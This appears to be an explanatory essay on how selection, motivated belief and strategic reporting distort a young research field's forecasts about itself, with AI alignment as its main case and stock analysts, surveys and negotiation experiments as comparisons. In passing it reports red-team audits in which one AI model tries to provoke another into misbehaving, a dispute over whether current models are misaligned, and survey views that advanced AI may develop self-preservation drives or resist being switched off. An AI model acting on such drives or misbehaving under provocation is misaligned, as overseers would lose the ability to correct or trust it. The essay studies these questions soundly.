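# How a young research field's uncertain future distorts its members' forecasts

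## What a field forecasts about itself, and how the forecast can be distorted

Governments, donors and journalists who want to know where a research field is heading usually ask the people who work in it. These insiders know the subject best, but they also have a stake in the answer, because their income, funding, status, hope or self-image can depend on whether others believe the forecast or whether it comes true. A stake can distort a forecast even when nobody lies, and the distortion is hard to detect in a young field, where few forecasts are old enough to check.

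Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, is a good example of a researcher forecasting his own field's future. Alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their makers intend. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that the problem "increasingly looks solvable" and that he had never been more optimistic, but that the hard part, aligning systems whose work people can no longer understand, remained unsolved. He cited Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By that measure, the company's models improved a great deal within six months of 2025. He also admitted that a worried internal memo he had written earlier that year had aged badly. All of this may be exactly right. But Anthropic would have little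 reason to pay for his team if the problem were trivial or hopeless, and a reader who cannot repeat the audits has to decide how much that matters.

### The forecasts a young field makes

Insiders in a young field get asked roughly the following.

- How large is the problem? David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his probability that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.
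- How hard is it? Leike reports that simple interventions work well on present models, and that his team made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody can easily check the quality of the work.
- How long will a solution take? In 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever. As AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) records, the team meant to solve alignment for superintelligent AI in four years, which puts the deadline in mid-2027. (An aim is not quite a forecast, but Leike told 80,000 Hours at the time that the approach was "pretty likely" to work.)
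- Will anyone still need the field? Leike thinks an automated alignment researcher is "in sight". He mentions an informal poll in which alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

Bridge engineers and oncologists also forecast their own success, but anyone can check their forecasts against a long record. Seth Herd worked on a US intelligence research programme about cognitive bias before turning to alignment. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, Herd argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, and that it compounds because it enters a long chain of thought at several stages.

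Funding is also less secure, since researchers in a field without a product have mostly promises to offer. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, describe a cycle in which researchers make a vague promise, use it to win funding and a protected space, and then face more specific requirements that grow out of the promise. Over repeated rounds, the gap between promise and work may narrow, or expectations may collapse more or less suddenly.

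In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) interviewed people who had lived through such a disappointment in xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients. In the early 1990s, a leading British company expected to run clinical trials in 1996. Looking back, one prominent researcher said, "I've never really quite understood why people were so optimistic". Failures of this kind can destroy a whole profession's credibility, and a young profession has little to lose because people are still arguing over whether it is a field at all. Nanotechnology grouped existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry under one name, which some scientists found constraining, as Borup and Konrad note.

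Members of a young field can also still leave it, because they have spent only a few years in it. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He makes the case at length in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, though he adds that he is not fully convinced of it. A later survey of working alignment researchers would leave him out, so the average view would be more pessimistic than before even if nobody who stayed had changed their mind.

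### Distortion and ordinary error

Distortion is the systematic gap between the forecast a field publishes and the disinterested estimate, which is the forecast that an equally informed person with no stake would give. The person must be equally informed because a difference in knowledge is not distortion. If insiders worry more than the public because they have read about more experiments, a disinterested person who had read about the same experiments would worry too.

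Even disinterested forecasters make random errors, but these fall on both sides and roughly cancel over many forecasts. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, used this to test the usual excuse for bad forecasts, which is poor data and models. If the excuse were true, he reasoned, the errors should average near zero and shrink as methods improve. Instead, costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels and 20.4% for roads, and forecasts did not become more accurate over seventy years of data. Rail passenger numbers were on average 51.4% below forecast.

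An average error like this is a fair but imperfect measure of distortion. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, on whose work Flyvbjerg builds, found that experts and laypeople share many errors of judgment. A planner with no stake in the railway might also have underestimated its cost, so some of that 44.7% could come from errors common to human planning rather than from the planners' interests.

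### Calibration and the Brier score

When forecasts are probabilities, checking them takes two measures. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures accuracy as a whole. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

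BS = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a researcher gives 90% to a trial finishing on time, 60% to the treatment working, and 20% to a rival laboratory publishing first. The trial finishes on time, the treatment fails, and the rival does not publish first. The squared differences between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.36 and 0.04, which average about 0.14. A forecast of 50% for every event would have scored 0.25 whatever happened.

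A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing little. Suppose 30 of 100 projects will succeed. Someone who knows only this base rate, the frequency of success among similar projects, and forecasts 30% for every project has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. An insider who knows the projects can sort them into fifty with a 50% chance of success and fifty with a 10% chance. If those figures hold, the score improves to 0.17. Now suppose a stake in the outcome leads the insider to raise every forecast by 20 percentage points, to 70% and 30%. The insider still ranks the projects correctly, but the score worsens to 0.21, no better than that of someone who knows only the base rate. Whether insiders' knowledge outweighs their distortion therefore depends on the size of each. The scores of clinical-trial investigators who forecast their own trials give some idea of the balance.

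Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by stating what they actually believe. Shading a forecast for effect worsens their expected score, but this deters them only if the outcome arrives and somebody keeps score. A forecast of human extinction meets neither condition. For rare events generally, distinguishing skilled forecasters from unskilled ones by Brier score can take more than a thousand forecasts.

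### The outside view is not an outsider's view

Taking the outside view means forecasting a case from the record of similar cases instead of from its own details. In Flyvbjerg's account, the forecaster first chooses a class of past cases that is broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable with the new case, then works out how their outcomes were distributed, and finally places the new case in that distribution.

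He illustrates this with a story from Kahneman, who belonged to a team writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall similar teams at the same stage. He said that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years. He also judged the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

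The expert was an insider with the same stake in the project as his colleagues, and he gave both forecasts. An outsider is a forecaster who does not work in the field, whether a specialist in something else, a trained forecaster or a member of the public. Outsiders often take the inside view too. For example, a newspaper reader who studies a laboratory's plan and finds it convincing has taken the inside view.

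Brown and Michael's interviews contain a similar contrast. They asked people who had watched xenotransplantation disappoint what they expected of stem cells, then the newer hope. A kidney surgeon reasoned from the biology and expected smaller obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was unnatural and using stem cells was not. A biotechnology researcher at Roslin, the Edinburgh institute known for its work on cloning, was closer to the laboratory than the surgeon. The researcher reasoned from the record of xenotransplantation and gene therapy and expected stem cells to run into the "same brick walls".

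Choosing a reference class is difficult for a young field. Flyvbjerg concedes that the choice gets harder when a technology has few precedents, and that the method can miss outcomes that have no precedent. A forecaster could compare alignment to earlier engineering safety problems, most of which engineers brought under control, or could treat it as the first attempt to control something smarter than its controllers. Forecasters with a stake in the result can pick the class that suits them, so the outside view does not remove distortion by itself.

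### Three sources of distortion

Distortion can enter when people decide whether to join, when members form their beliefs, and when they speak. In one line:

published forecast − disinterested estimate = selection + motivated belief + strategic reporting

Selection distorts a field's forecast when people with certain beliefs are more likely to join the field, stay in it or answer its surveys. Motivated belief distorts it when members gather, weigh or remember evidence in a way that favours a conclusion they want, usually without knowing it. Strategic reporting distorts it when members state something different from what they believe because of the effect the statement will have.

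Suppose a hundred equally informed people consider joining a new field. Fifty of them put the chance that its problem will do serious harm at 5%, and fifty put it at 35%. The average, 20%, will serve as the disinterested estimate. Only the more worried fifty join, so the field's average is 35% even though nobody in it has reasoned badly. Some years later, with no new evidence, the members have persuaded themselves that the chance is 42%. In public they say 50%, because that figure gets press coverage. Of the 30-point distortion, 15 points come from selection, 7 from motivated belief and 8 from strategic reporting.

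The same people also forecast whether they will solve the problem within ten years, and here the parts come out differently.

| | Chance of serious harm | Chance of a solution in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested estimate | 20% | 30% |
| Joiners, before the stake affects them | 35% | 40% |
| What members now believe | 42% | 55% |
| What members publish | 50% | 50% |

Members publicly understate the chance of a solution, since a donor who heard 55% might conclude that the work would get done without more money. The parts of the distortion are +10, +15 and −5. Parts with opposite signs can cancel completely, so a field may publish an accurate number for bad reasons.

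The sum always comes out right, because each step starts where the previous one stopped. For that reason it proves nothing about causes. Its use is to keep the parts separate, since they call for different remedies. An anonymous survey might bring out the 42% behind the 50%, but it would do nothing about the sceptics who never joined. Flyvbjerg draws part of the same distinction when he separates optimism bias, which he calls self-deception, from strategic misrepresentation, which he calls lying. He expects self-deception to explain more where political and organisational pressure is low, and lying to explain more where it is high. (Strategic reporting is the wider term: it also covers emphasis, rounding and keeping quiet.)

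The parts also interact. If the fifty sceptics had joined, they might have drifted by two points, compared with seven for the worried fifty. The published 50% will attract alarmed recruits and put off calm ones, so strategic reporting this year affects selection next year. People who repeat a figure in public for long enough may also come to believe it.

### Why the direction is not given in advance

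Members of a field forecast both the gravity of a problem and its solvability. Gravity is how much harm the problem will do if nobody solves it. Solvability is how likely the field's work is to solve it. Members can gain from a high figure for both, but a reader who assumes that insiders exaggerate and marks everything down hasn't distinguished between the two forecasts.

Donors have most reason to fund a field whose problem is grave, tractable and not yet solved. If the chance of a disaster is 20% and the field's work would cut it to 10%, a donor's money helps to remove ten percentage points of risk. It removes none if there was no danger to begin with, if the work makes no difference, or if the problem would have gone away unaided. In *Outsiders* (1963), the sociologist Howard Becker described this pattern among people who enforce rules for a living. They need to show results, but too much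 success would end their jobs, so, according to Becker, they claim both that the problem is nearly solved and that it is worse than ever.

Many honest statements have the same form. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has written that political will and heavy investment in safety could cut the existential risk from misaligned AI to 7%. Transformer quotes him as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". That claim would be very useful to a fundraiser, but it may also be correct. A forecast's convenience for the person who makes it is weak evidence against it.

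Other stakes bias forecasts in other directions. A high estimate of difficulty excuses slow progress and makes any progress more prestigious, while a low one reassures an employer who wants to ship a product. A short timetable attracts money now but damages reputations when the deadline is missed. Borup and Konrad see a tendency towards positive expectations across science and technology, though they allow that negative ones may dominate some fields for a time. AI may be such a field, at least in the press. Audétat (2022) set out to explain, in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, why pessimistic stories about AI have competed so well for attention.

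### AI alignment as the main case

Alignment research has all of these features, so it is the main case here. Some of its members work inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems and others in organisations that exist because of the danger from those systems, so their employers do not all benefit from the same forecast. Their forecasts differ widely. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, a colleague of Leike's at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* rejects that view of current models and traces their misbehaviour mainly to poor incentives in training. Insiders also accuse one another of bias, in both directions, and no outcome has yet shown which of them is right.

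## Who joins the field and who stays out

The earlier example of selection allowed only two opinions, but real opinions vary by degree. A few lines of algebra show how much the members' average opinion can then differ from the general average, even when no member reasons badly.

### The average above a threshold

The algebra is easier in log-odds than in probabilities. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 for 50%, about −1 for 27% and about −2 for 12%.

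Suppose that people's private estimates of some danger, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that only people whose estimate exceeds a threshold t join the field. Let z = (t − μ)/σ, the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(z) the share of the curve that lies below z, so that a share 1 − Φ(z) of people join. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the joiners' average is

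(∫ u φ(u) du, from z to infinity) / (1 − Φ(z))

The slope of φ at u is −u φ(u), so the integral comes to exactly φ(z). Multiplying by σ and adding μ turns the result back into log-odds:

mean of the joiners = μ + σ × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

If the general mean is −2 (12%), the standard deviation is 1 and the threshold is −1 (27%), then z is 1. Since 1 − Φ(1) is 0.159, about one person in six joins. The ratio of φ(1), which is 0.242, to 1 − Φ(1) is 1.53, so the joiners' mean is near −0.5. That corresponds to 38%, about three times the general 12%.

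| Estimate needed to join | Share who join | Joiners' average | Average of those who stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50% | 23% | 6% |
| 27% | 16% | 38% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% | 59% | 11% |

(The averages are mean log-odds turned back into probabilities.)

The gap also grows with disagreement. With the threshold still at 27%, doubling the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the joiners' average to 57%, and halving it from 1 to 0.5 lowers the average to 31%. Opinions about a young field probably vary widely because there is so little evidence, so selection should matter more there than in an old field.

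Members do seem to reason badly if they know how many people looked at the same question and stayed out, and ignore those people's opinion. But people who decide against a career in the field rarely publish their reasons, and members mostly meet other members, so they may not know how many stayed out.

Members also choose what to work on, and this affects their forecasts of success. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational agents who start from different beliefs tend to be too optimistic about whatever they choose to do. Agents pick the action they think is most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to pick one whose chances they overestimated than one they underestimated. For example, suppose a researcher can choose among three approaches, each with a true 30% chance of working, and each estimate is independently as likely to be 10 points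 too high as 10 points too low. Seven times out of eight, the researcher gives at least one approach a 40% chance and picks it. On average, such researchers give their chosen approach a 37.5% chance of working.

People who think a problem is trivial and people who think it is hopeless both have reason to work on something else, so forecasts of difficulty may have two thresholds for joining the field. If the thresholds lie one standard deviation either side of the mean, the field's average is exactly right, but its members' estimates vary only about half as much as everyone's, so selection alone would make them look like experts converging on an answer.

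### Stock analysts

This process is hard to observe in a research field because nobody records who considered joining. Stockbrokers' analysts leave a record of similar choices. They choose which companies to cover, publish ratings of them and can stop at any time, and the companies' later profits show how good the ratings were. McNichols and O'Brien (1997), in *Self-selection and analyst coverage*, used this record to study which companies analysts take up and drop.

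McNichols and O'Brien took their data from a commercial database of analysts' reports for July 1987 to December 1994. Sun and Liu (2010) reused the data in *Analysts' decision on initiating or discontinuing coverage and future firm performance* and described how the sample was built. McNichols and O'Brien drew analysts at random from 1,832 who met their conditions, and ended up with 523 analysts and 3,774 stocks. They counted a stock as newly added only if it appeared more than six months after the analyst first appeared, because the analyst might have covered an earlier one before the database began. They then compared the first ratings of added stocks, and the last ratings of dropped ones, with ratings of stocks that the analysts covered continuously.

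| | Buy or strong buy | Hold | Sell or strong sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating of a newly added stock | 69% | 29% | 2% |
| Later rating of a stock already covered | 49% | 41% | 10% |
| Last rating before dropping a stock | 40% | 50% | 11% |
| Rating of a stock the analyst went on to rate again | 57% | 35% | 8% |

Analysts tended to start covering stocks they liked and stop covering those they no longer liked, so anyone who averaged the published ratings would have missed most of the negative opinions.

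The analysts were partly right about the stocks they liked. In the following financial year, the median added company earned a return on equity (profit as a share of shareholders' capital) 6.0 percentage points above the norm for its industry, compared with 4.4 points for companies already covered. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997) reports that returns were lower at the companies that analysts dropped, and lower still at those that none of the sampled analysts covered. So the choice of companies reflected real knowledge, but the same account reports that analysts' earnings forecasts were persistently too optimistic. Analysts can choose well and still be too optimistic because a high estimate can reflect either a good company or an error in its favour, and picking the highest estimates selects for both.

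Selection also does not fully explain the optimism. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) compares the hypothesis that analysts pick their favourites and sincerely overrate them with the hypothesis that a conflict of interest leads them to distort their views (good news brings a brokerage more trades, for example). In a monograph on analysts' independence, Francis, Chen and colleagues (2004) found evidence of incentives, self-selection and cognitive bias together.

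### Who leaves and who answers

Sun and Liu found that companies did worse after a stock analyst dropped them than continuously covered companies with the same rating, so the decision to drop a company reflected bad news that the last rating had left out. The opinions of people who leave a research field probably go missing in a similar way. Garriga-Alonso published his reasons for leaving alignment work, but most people take another job without publishing theirs.

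Leiter Reports (2010), a philosophy blog, carried a statement by an atheist philosopher who was giving up the philosophy of religion. The philosopher thought others had already made the case for atheism about as well as anyone could, and had come to dread teaching the opposing arguments, which seemed so bad that they "bored and disgusted" the philosopher. The philosopher left the field because they had become more confident in atheism. In the worked example, if the least worried quarter of the joiners left for similar reasons, the average forecast among those who remained would rise from 38% to 42%.

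Surveys add another round of selection, because people choose whether to answer. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013 about the arrival of machines that could do most human jobs and the long-run effect on humanity. Their request said that Bostrom would also use the answers in his forthcoming book on superintelligence. The two groups that had attended conferences Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted answered far more often than the other two.

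| Group | Invited | Answered | Mean probability of an existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 549 | 31% | 18% |

The conference-goers interested in general AI made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. Weighting each group by the number invited would lower the overall figure from 18% to about 12%. That still assumes that the people who didn't reply thought like the members of their group who did, and nobody can be confident of that when nine in ten of the Greek researchers didn't reply. The groups hardly differed on timing, and each gave a median date between 2040 and 2050 for an even chance of such machines. But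 their forecasts of the harm diverged, as one would expect if people attend conferences on AI's risks because they worry about them.

### When the joiners are right

So far, the people who join the field have differed from everyone else only in their opinions. But they may also know more, since people who know more about a danger may be more likely both to fear it and to work on it. Epidemiology attracts people who believe that viruses cause disease, but that is no reason to discount epidemiologists' views. If good arguments persuade people to join, the field's average estimate of the danger will be higher than the general population's, just as it would be if the field attracted anxious people.

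The formula can account for both knowledge and temperament. Suppose each person's distance from the general mean is the sum of two independent, normally distributed parts, one from how much of the evidence they have seen and one from temperament. The joiners' average distance from the mean then divides between the parts in proportion to their variances. If each part accounts for half the variance, half of the joiners' 1.53 points of log-odds comes from knowledge. An equally informed person of average temperament would then say about 22%, so the field's 38% is too high and the general public's 12% is too low. If knowledge accounts for all of the variance, that person would say 38%, and the field's estimate is not distorted. If temperament accounts for all of it, that person would say 12%.

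People who join the field and people who stay out may know different things, rather than more or less of the same thing. A sceptic who has spent ten years training neural networks and a worrier who has spent ten years on arguments about future systems have each seen evidence the other hasn't, and the best estimate would draw on both. Neither the joiners' average forecast nor the outsiders' would be right, and it would matter a good deal which group had seen more.

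Selection also affects the people insiders are usually compared with. A professional forecaster who comes to believe that AI is very dangerous may stop forecasting elections and become a safety researcher, which lowers the average risk estimate among the remaining forecasters. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) make a similar point about AI researchers in general, whose choice of career could bias their estimates of the danger downwards. People who think AI is very dangerous are presumably less willing to build it.

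The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size depends on how many people move. In the worked example, everyone above the threshold left, and the average among those who remained fell from 12% to 9%. If only one in ten of those above the threshold had left, the average would have fallen by about a quarter of a percentage point. Few forecasters change profession over a forecast, so this probably explains little of the gap between AI specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions. The effect could be much larger among AI researchers, since they all chose to work on AI.

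### Field's survey of AI experts

If knowledge drives concern, the least concerned experts should also be the least familiar with the case for concern. Field (2025) looked for this pattern in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 usable responses, a rate of about 10%. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only 9%, ten people at most, were AI safety researchers, and most of these had come through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey.

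Their opinions fell into two clusters. Respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. Respondents who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. The groups overlapped on some points. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated.

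Field then asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals are. According to the paper's abstract, 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results are less stark. In those, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with such concepts. Of those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

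Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but differences in temperament would explain the data equally well. People already inclined to worry about AI will read the literature and pick up its vocabulary, while those who find the first article silly will read no further. The survey also tested knowledge of the field's own jargon, which partly reflects how much time a person has spent among its members. Half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most did not know the standard name for the argument. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was also weak, at −0.23, which means that one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

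Two of Field's other results count slightly against the idea that sceptics simply know less. The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with empirical machine learning, so each side had gaps in its knowledge. Field also randomly assigned respondents one of four short readings, including an excerpt by AI researcher Stuart Russell on alignment and a magazine article that left out existential risk. Opinions moved towards concern, but the shift was small enough to be due to chance. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, one might expect Russell's excerpt to have shifted opinions more, though a five-minute reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

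### Beliefs before entry

Separating knowledge from temperament would require recording people's estimates before they met the field's arguments, then following both those who joined and those who didn't. If knowledge matters most, future members should start out close to everyone else and become more worried as they read, and people who read as much but chose other careers should become about as worried. If temperament matters most, future members should start out more worried than other people, and reading should change their estimates little. It would help to assign the reading at random, as Field did, but over months, and to score both groups on questions that resolve within a year or two, since the analysts' choices could be shown to reflect knowledge only after the companies had reported their profits.

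Kestin and Soares held an event at Harvard in March 2026 whose audience selected itself somewhat as a field's members do. Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation known for its pessimism about AI, spoke about his co-authored book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered an anonymous poll both before and after the talk. Before it, their median probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was already around 50%, assuming AI companies went largely unimpeded. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question that didn't include that assumption.

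People who had heard little of the arguments arrived at the talk about as worried as people who had heard a great deal. This may reflect temperament, with worry coming before knowledge, but it may also reflect who chose to attend. Probably, those who barely knew the subject but still attended a talk with that title were already worried, and unworried newcomers stayed home. This selection could hide a real link between knowledge and concern.

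The talk moved newcomers most. Among those with little prior knowledge, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Their average rise was 12 percentage points, compared with 3 points among those who had heard a great deal. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The newcomers' shift suggests that the arguments do persuade people, but there was no comparison group, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard for an hour. Because the poll was anonymous, nobody can find out which respondents later went to work on AI safety.

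## How interest and identity change what members believe

People who join a field gain reasons to want certain conclusions to be true. Their salaries, friendships and reputations come to depend on the problem mattering and on their approach to it working. In the worked example, members' estimate of the chance of a solution rose from 40% to 55% without any new evidence. Psychologists have studied for decades how honest people could change their beliefs this way, and they still disagree about how often it happens.

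### Wanted conclusions need a justification

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people can't simply believe what they like. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if the case holds up. But the wish biases how they build the case. For example, a student who wants to believe they will succeed academically may recall more past successes than failures. The memories can all be accurate, and the student won't notice that a different wish would have brought different ones to mind.

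People also want to be right, and this can work against the first motive. Kunda reviewed experiments in which participants who expected to justify their judgments to others considered more alternatives and made several common errors less often. This expectation helped only if participants had it before they saw the information, and it didn't help if they knew no better way of reasoning.

If Kunda is right, having a stake in a conclusion should distort people's beliefs most where the evidence is weakest. An engineer who wants a bridge to hold can't easily explain away a failed load test. But a researcher who wants a safety method to work on AI systems that don't exist yet has to argue from analogies, and can usually find one that supports the method.

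### Choosing, weighing and remembering evidence

Seth Herd's *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* collects measurements of motivated reasoning at each stage of forming a belief, though many of the experiments concern confirmation bias, which favours beliefs that people already hold, whether or not they want them to be true. The two biases usually occur together in a research field, since people mostly want to have been right.

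People first choose what to read. In a typical experiment, they see a list of article titles and pick some. A 2009 meta-analysis by William Hart and colleagues found that the odds of choosing an article on one's own side were, on average, 1.92 times the odds of choosing an opposing one. At that ratio, someone who would read 40% of the opposing articles on offer would read about 56% of the supporting ones.

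A logic test shows how motives can affect reasoning. Participants see four cards and must say which to turn over to test a rule such as "every card with a vowel on the front has an odd number on the back". The card showing an even number could break the rule, but only about a quarter of people turn it over, according to a meta-analysis of 228 experiments that Herd cites. Most people therefore fail even when they have no reason to want the rule to be true or false. Erica Dawson and colleagues gave people rules that they would want to be false, such as one implying that they might die early. About 50% of them correctly looked for evidence against the rule, compared with about 15% of those who had no reason to want it to be false. Participants were able to reason well, but they were more likely to do so when they disliked the conclusion.

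People can also bend a conclusion by choosing when to stop looking. Suppose each new result is equally likely to favour a method or to count against it, and the method's inventor reads up to three results but stops as soon as the favourable ones are ahead. Half the time the inventor stops after one good result. Another eighth of the time, a bad result comes first and two good ones follow. So five inventors in eight end up with a favourable balance of evidence for a method that the results don't favour at all. (The average balance is still zero, because the other three see worse runs. A head count of inventors would mislead, but an average of their evidence would not.)

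People then weigh what they have read, and their politics can bias their judgement. Peter Ditto and colleagues combined experiments on this bias in a meta-analysis and found a moderate effect. Herd translates it into a difference of roughly 8–16% in ratings of the same evidence, such as 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge (2006) told all their participants to be objective, but still found differences of 30–40% among those with strong beliefs and more knowledge. These participants spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used the time to argue against them. On average, they listed more than six thoughts dismissing each opposing argument and about half a thought in its favour.

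Memory seems to matter less, at least in experiments. People remember arguments that support their views about 10% better in some studies, no better in others, and occasionally worse. But most of these experiments ask people to recall a list they have recently seen. They don't measure which arguments come to mind unprompted months later, when people are writing a grant application.

Forecasters must first decide how to set out the question, and that choice can change their answer. Herd compares two well-known arguments about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six steps that must all happen for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%. Soares listed three conditions that must all hold for things to go well, thought each unlikely, and put the chance of disaster above 90%. Suppose someone gives each of Carlsmith's steps a 60%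 chance and each of Soares's conditions a 45% chance. None of these answers is extreme, but the first list gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the second a 91% chance. Herd doesn't think either man is trapped in his framing, and found no experiment that measures how much framing matters in arguments of this kind.

### Whether small biases compound

Most of these effects are modest, but Herd argues they multiply, because each stage supplies the material for the next. A person who reads more supporting articles, rates each one a little too highly and remembers it a little too well has made three errors in the same direction. Colleagues then pass on evidence they have filtered in the same way. Herd expresses each bias as a multiplier on the odds of the favoured belief and estimates the combined multiplier for four kinds of people.

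| Stage | Very careful debiaser | Careful about choosing evidence | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Choosing evidence | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Weighing evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.4 |
| Recalling it later | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| All four again, through trusted colleagues | 1.25 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 10.1 |
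| Belief, where the evidence supports 50% | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

For the typical thinker, the combined multiplier is 9. Herd lowers it to 6.6 because the stages may not all push in the same direction. A multiplier of 6.6 raises a 50% belief to 86%. The second column is meant to resemble an average scientist.

Herd calls the numbers very rough, and the framing figures pure guesses. Without the framing figures, the typical thinker still ends up at 81%. Removing the figures for choosing evidence has a larger effect and gives 66%. This makes the table harder to apply to insiders, who usually know all the main arguments in their field. Herd suggests that experts instead choose which arguments to take seriously, which is plausible, but Hart's experiments didn't measure it.

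Converting ratings to odds is a more basic difficulty. Rating friendly evidence 12% higher doesn't generally multiply the odds by 1.12, because the effect depends on how much evidence there is. Suppose each side has ten arguments, and each argument would double the odds in that side's favor, so the fair answer is 50%. Someone who gives the friendly arguments 12% more weight (in log-odds) ends up at 70%. With one argument on each side, the same bias gives 52%. The stages may also overlap. Taber and Lodge's participants judged arguments partly by recalling objections to them, so their ratings already included some memory bias, and multiplying by a separate figure for memory would count that bias twice.

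Compounding still seems likely, because few people who select evidence in their own favour will fully correct for it later. The table doesn't show how large the total effect is. Measuring it would require an experiment that assigns people a stake and follows them from the first reading to the final forecast.

### Plaintiffs and defendants

Researchers have run shorter versions of that experiment by assigning people a side at random. The two sides start out alike on average, so any later difference in belief must come from the assignment.

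Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, had 98 business students negotiate a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Half played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and half the defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of testimony and knew the other side had too. Each student guessed what a judge had awarded based on the same materials, and earned money or course credit for guessing well. Each plaintiff and defendant then had 30 minutes to settle, with legal fees mounting. If they failed, the judge's decision applied.

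The judge had awarded $30,560. In the ordinary version of the experiment, plaintiffs guessed an average of $21,783 more than defendants. The guesses of pairs who failed to settle had been $41,800 apart, compared with $6,562 for those who settled. Babcock and colleagues asked another group to list the weaknesses of their own case before guessing. Their average gap was $4,676, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% in the ordinary version. The students had already read everything they needed to guess better, but those who weren't prompted seem to have neglected the parts that hurt their case.

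It also matters when people acquire a stake. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes a related experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the case and others only after they had read it and made their guess. The experiment tested the idea that people find it easier to read in a biased way than to change a fair estimate they have already made. Learning the role first widened the gap between the two sides' guesses by 0.93 standard deviations.

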